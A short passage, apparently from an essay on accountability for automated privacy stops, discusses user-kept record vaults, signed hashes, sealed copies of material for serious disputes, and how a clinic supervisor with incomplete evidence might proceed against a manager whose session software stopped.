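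If an employer or provider might destroy evidence, the best protection is a copy kept by the user. Perez proposes a personal "vault" for important medical and financial records, stored where the agent can't reach them. The manager could use a similar vault to keep her own drafts and the notice explaining why the software stopped her session. A signed hash would show whether she had altered these records. But wanting to appeal shouldn't be enough to entitle her to a copy of the patient's letter.

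The minimal record should be the default for privacy stops, since most will never lead to a dispute. The software should add a sealed copy of the material when the stop has serious consequences or somebody has already objected. Han and Boyle acknowledge that logging everything can be intrusive, and suggest that a supervisor with incomplete evidence should add monitoring, make a narrower claim or fall back on a restriction that other evidence supports. The clinic, for example, could continue to hold one letter without accusing the manager of breaking a rule if it can no longer prove that she did.
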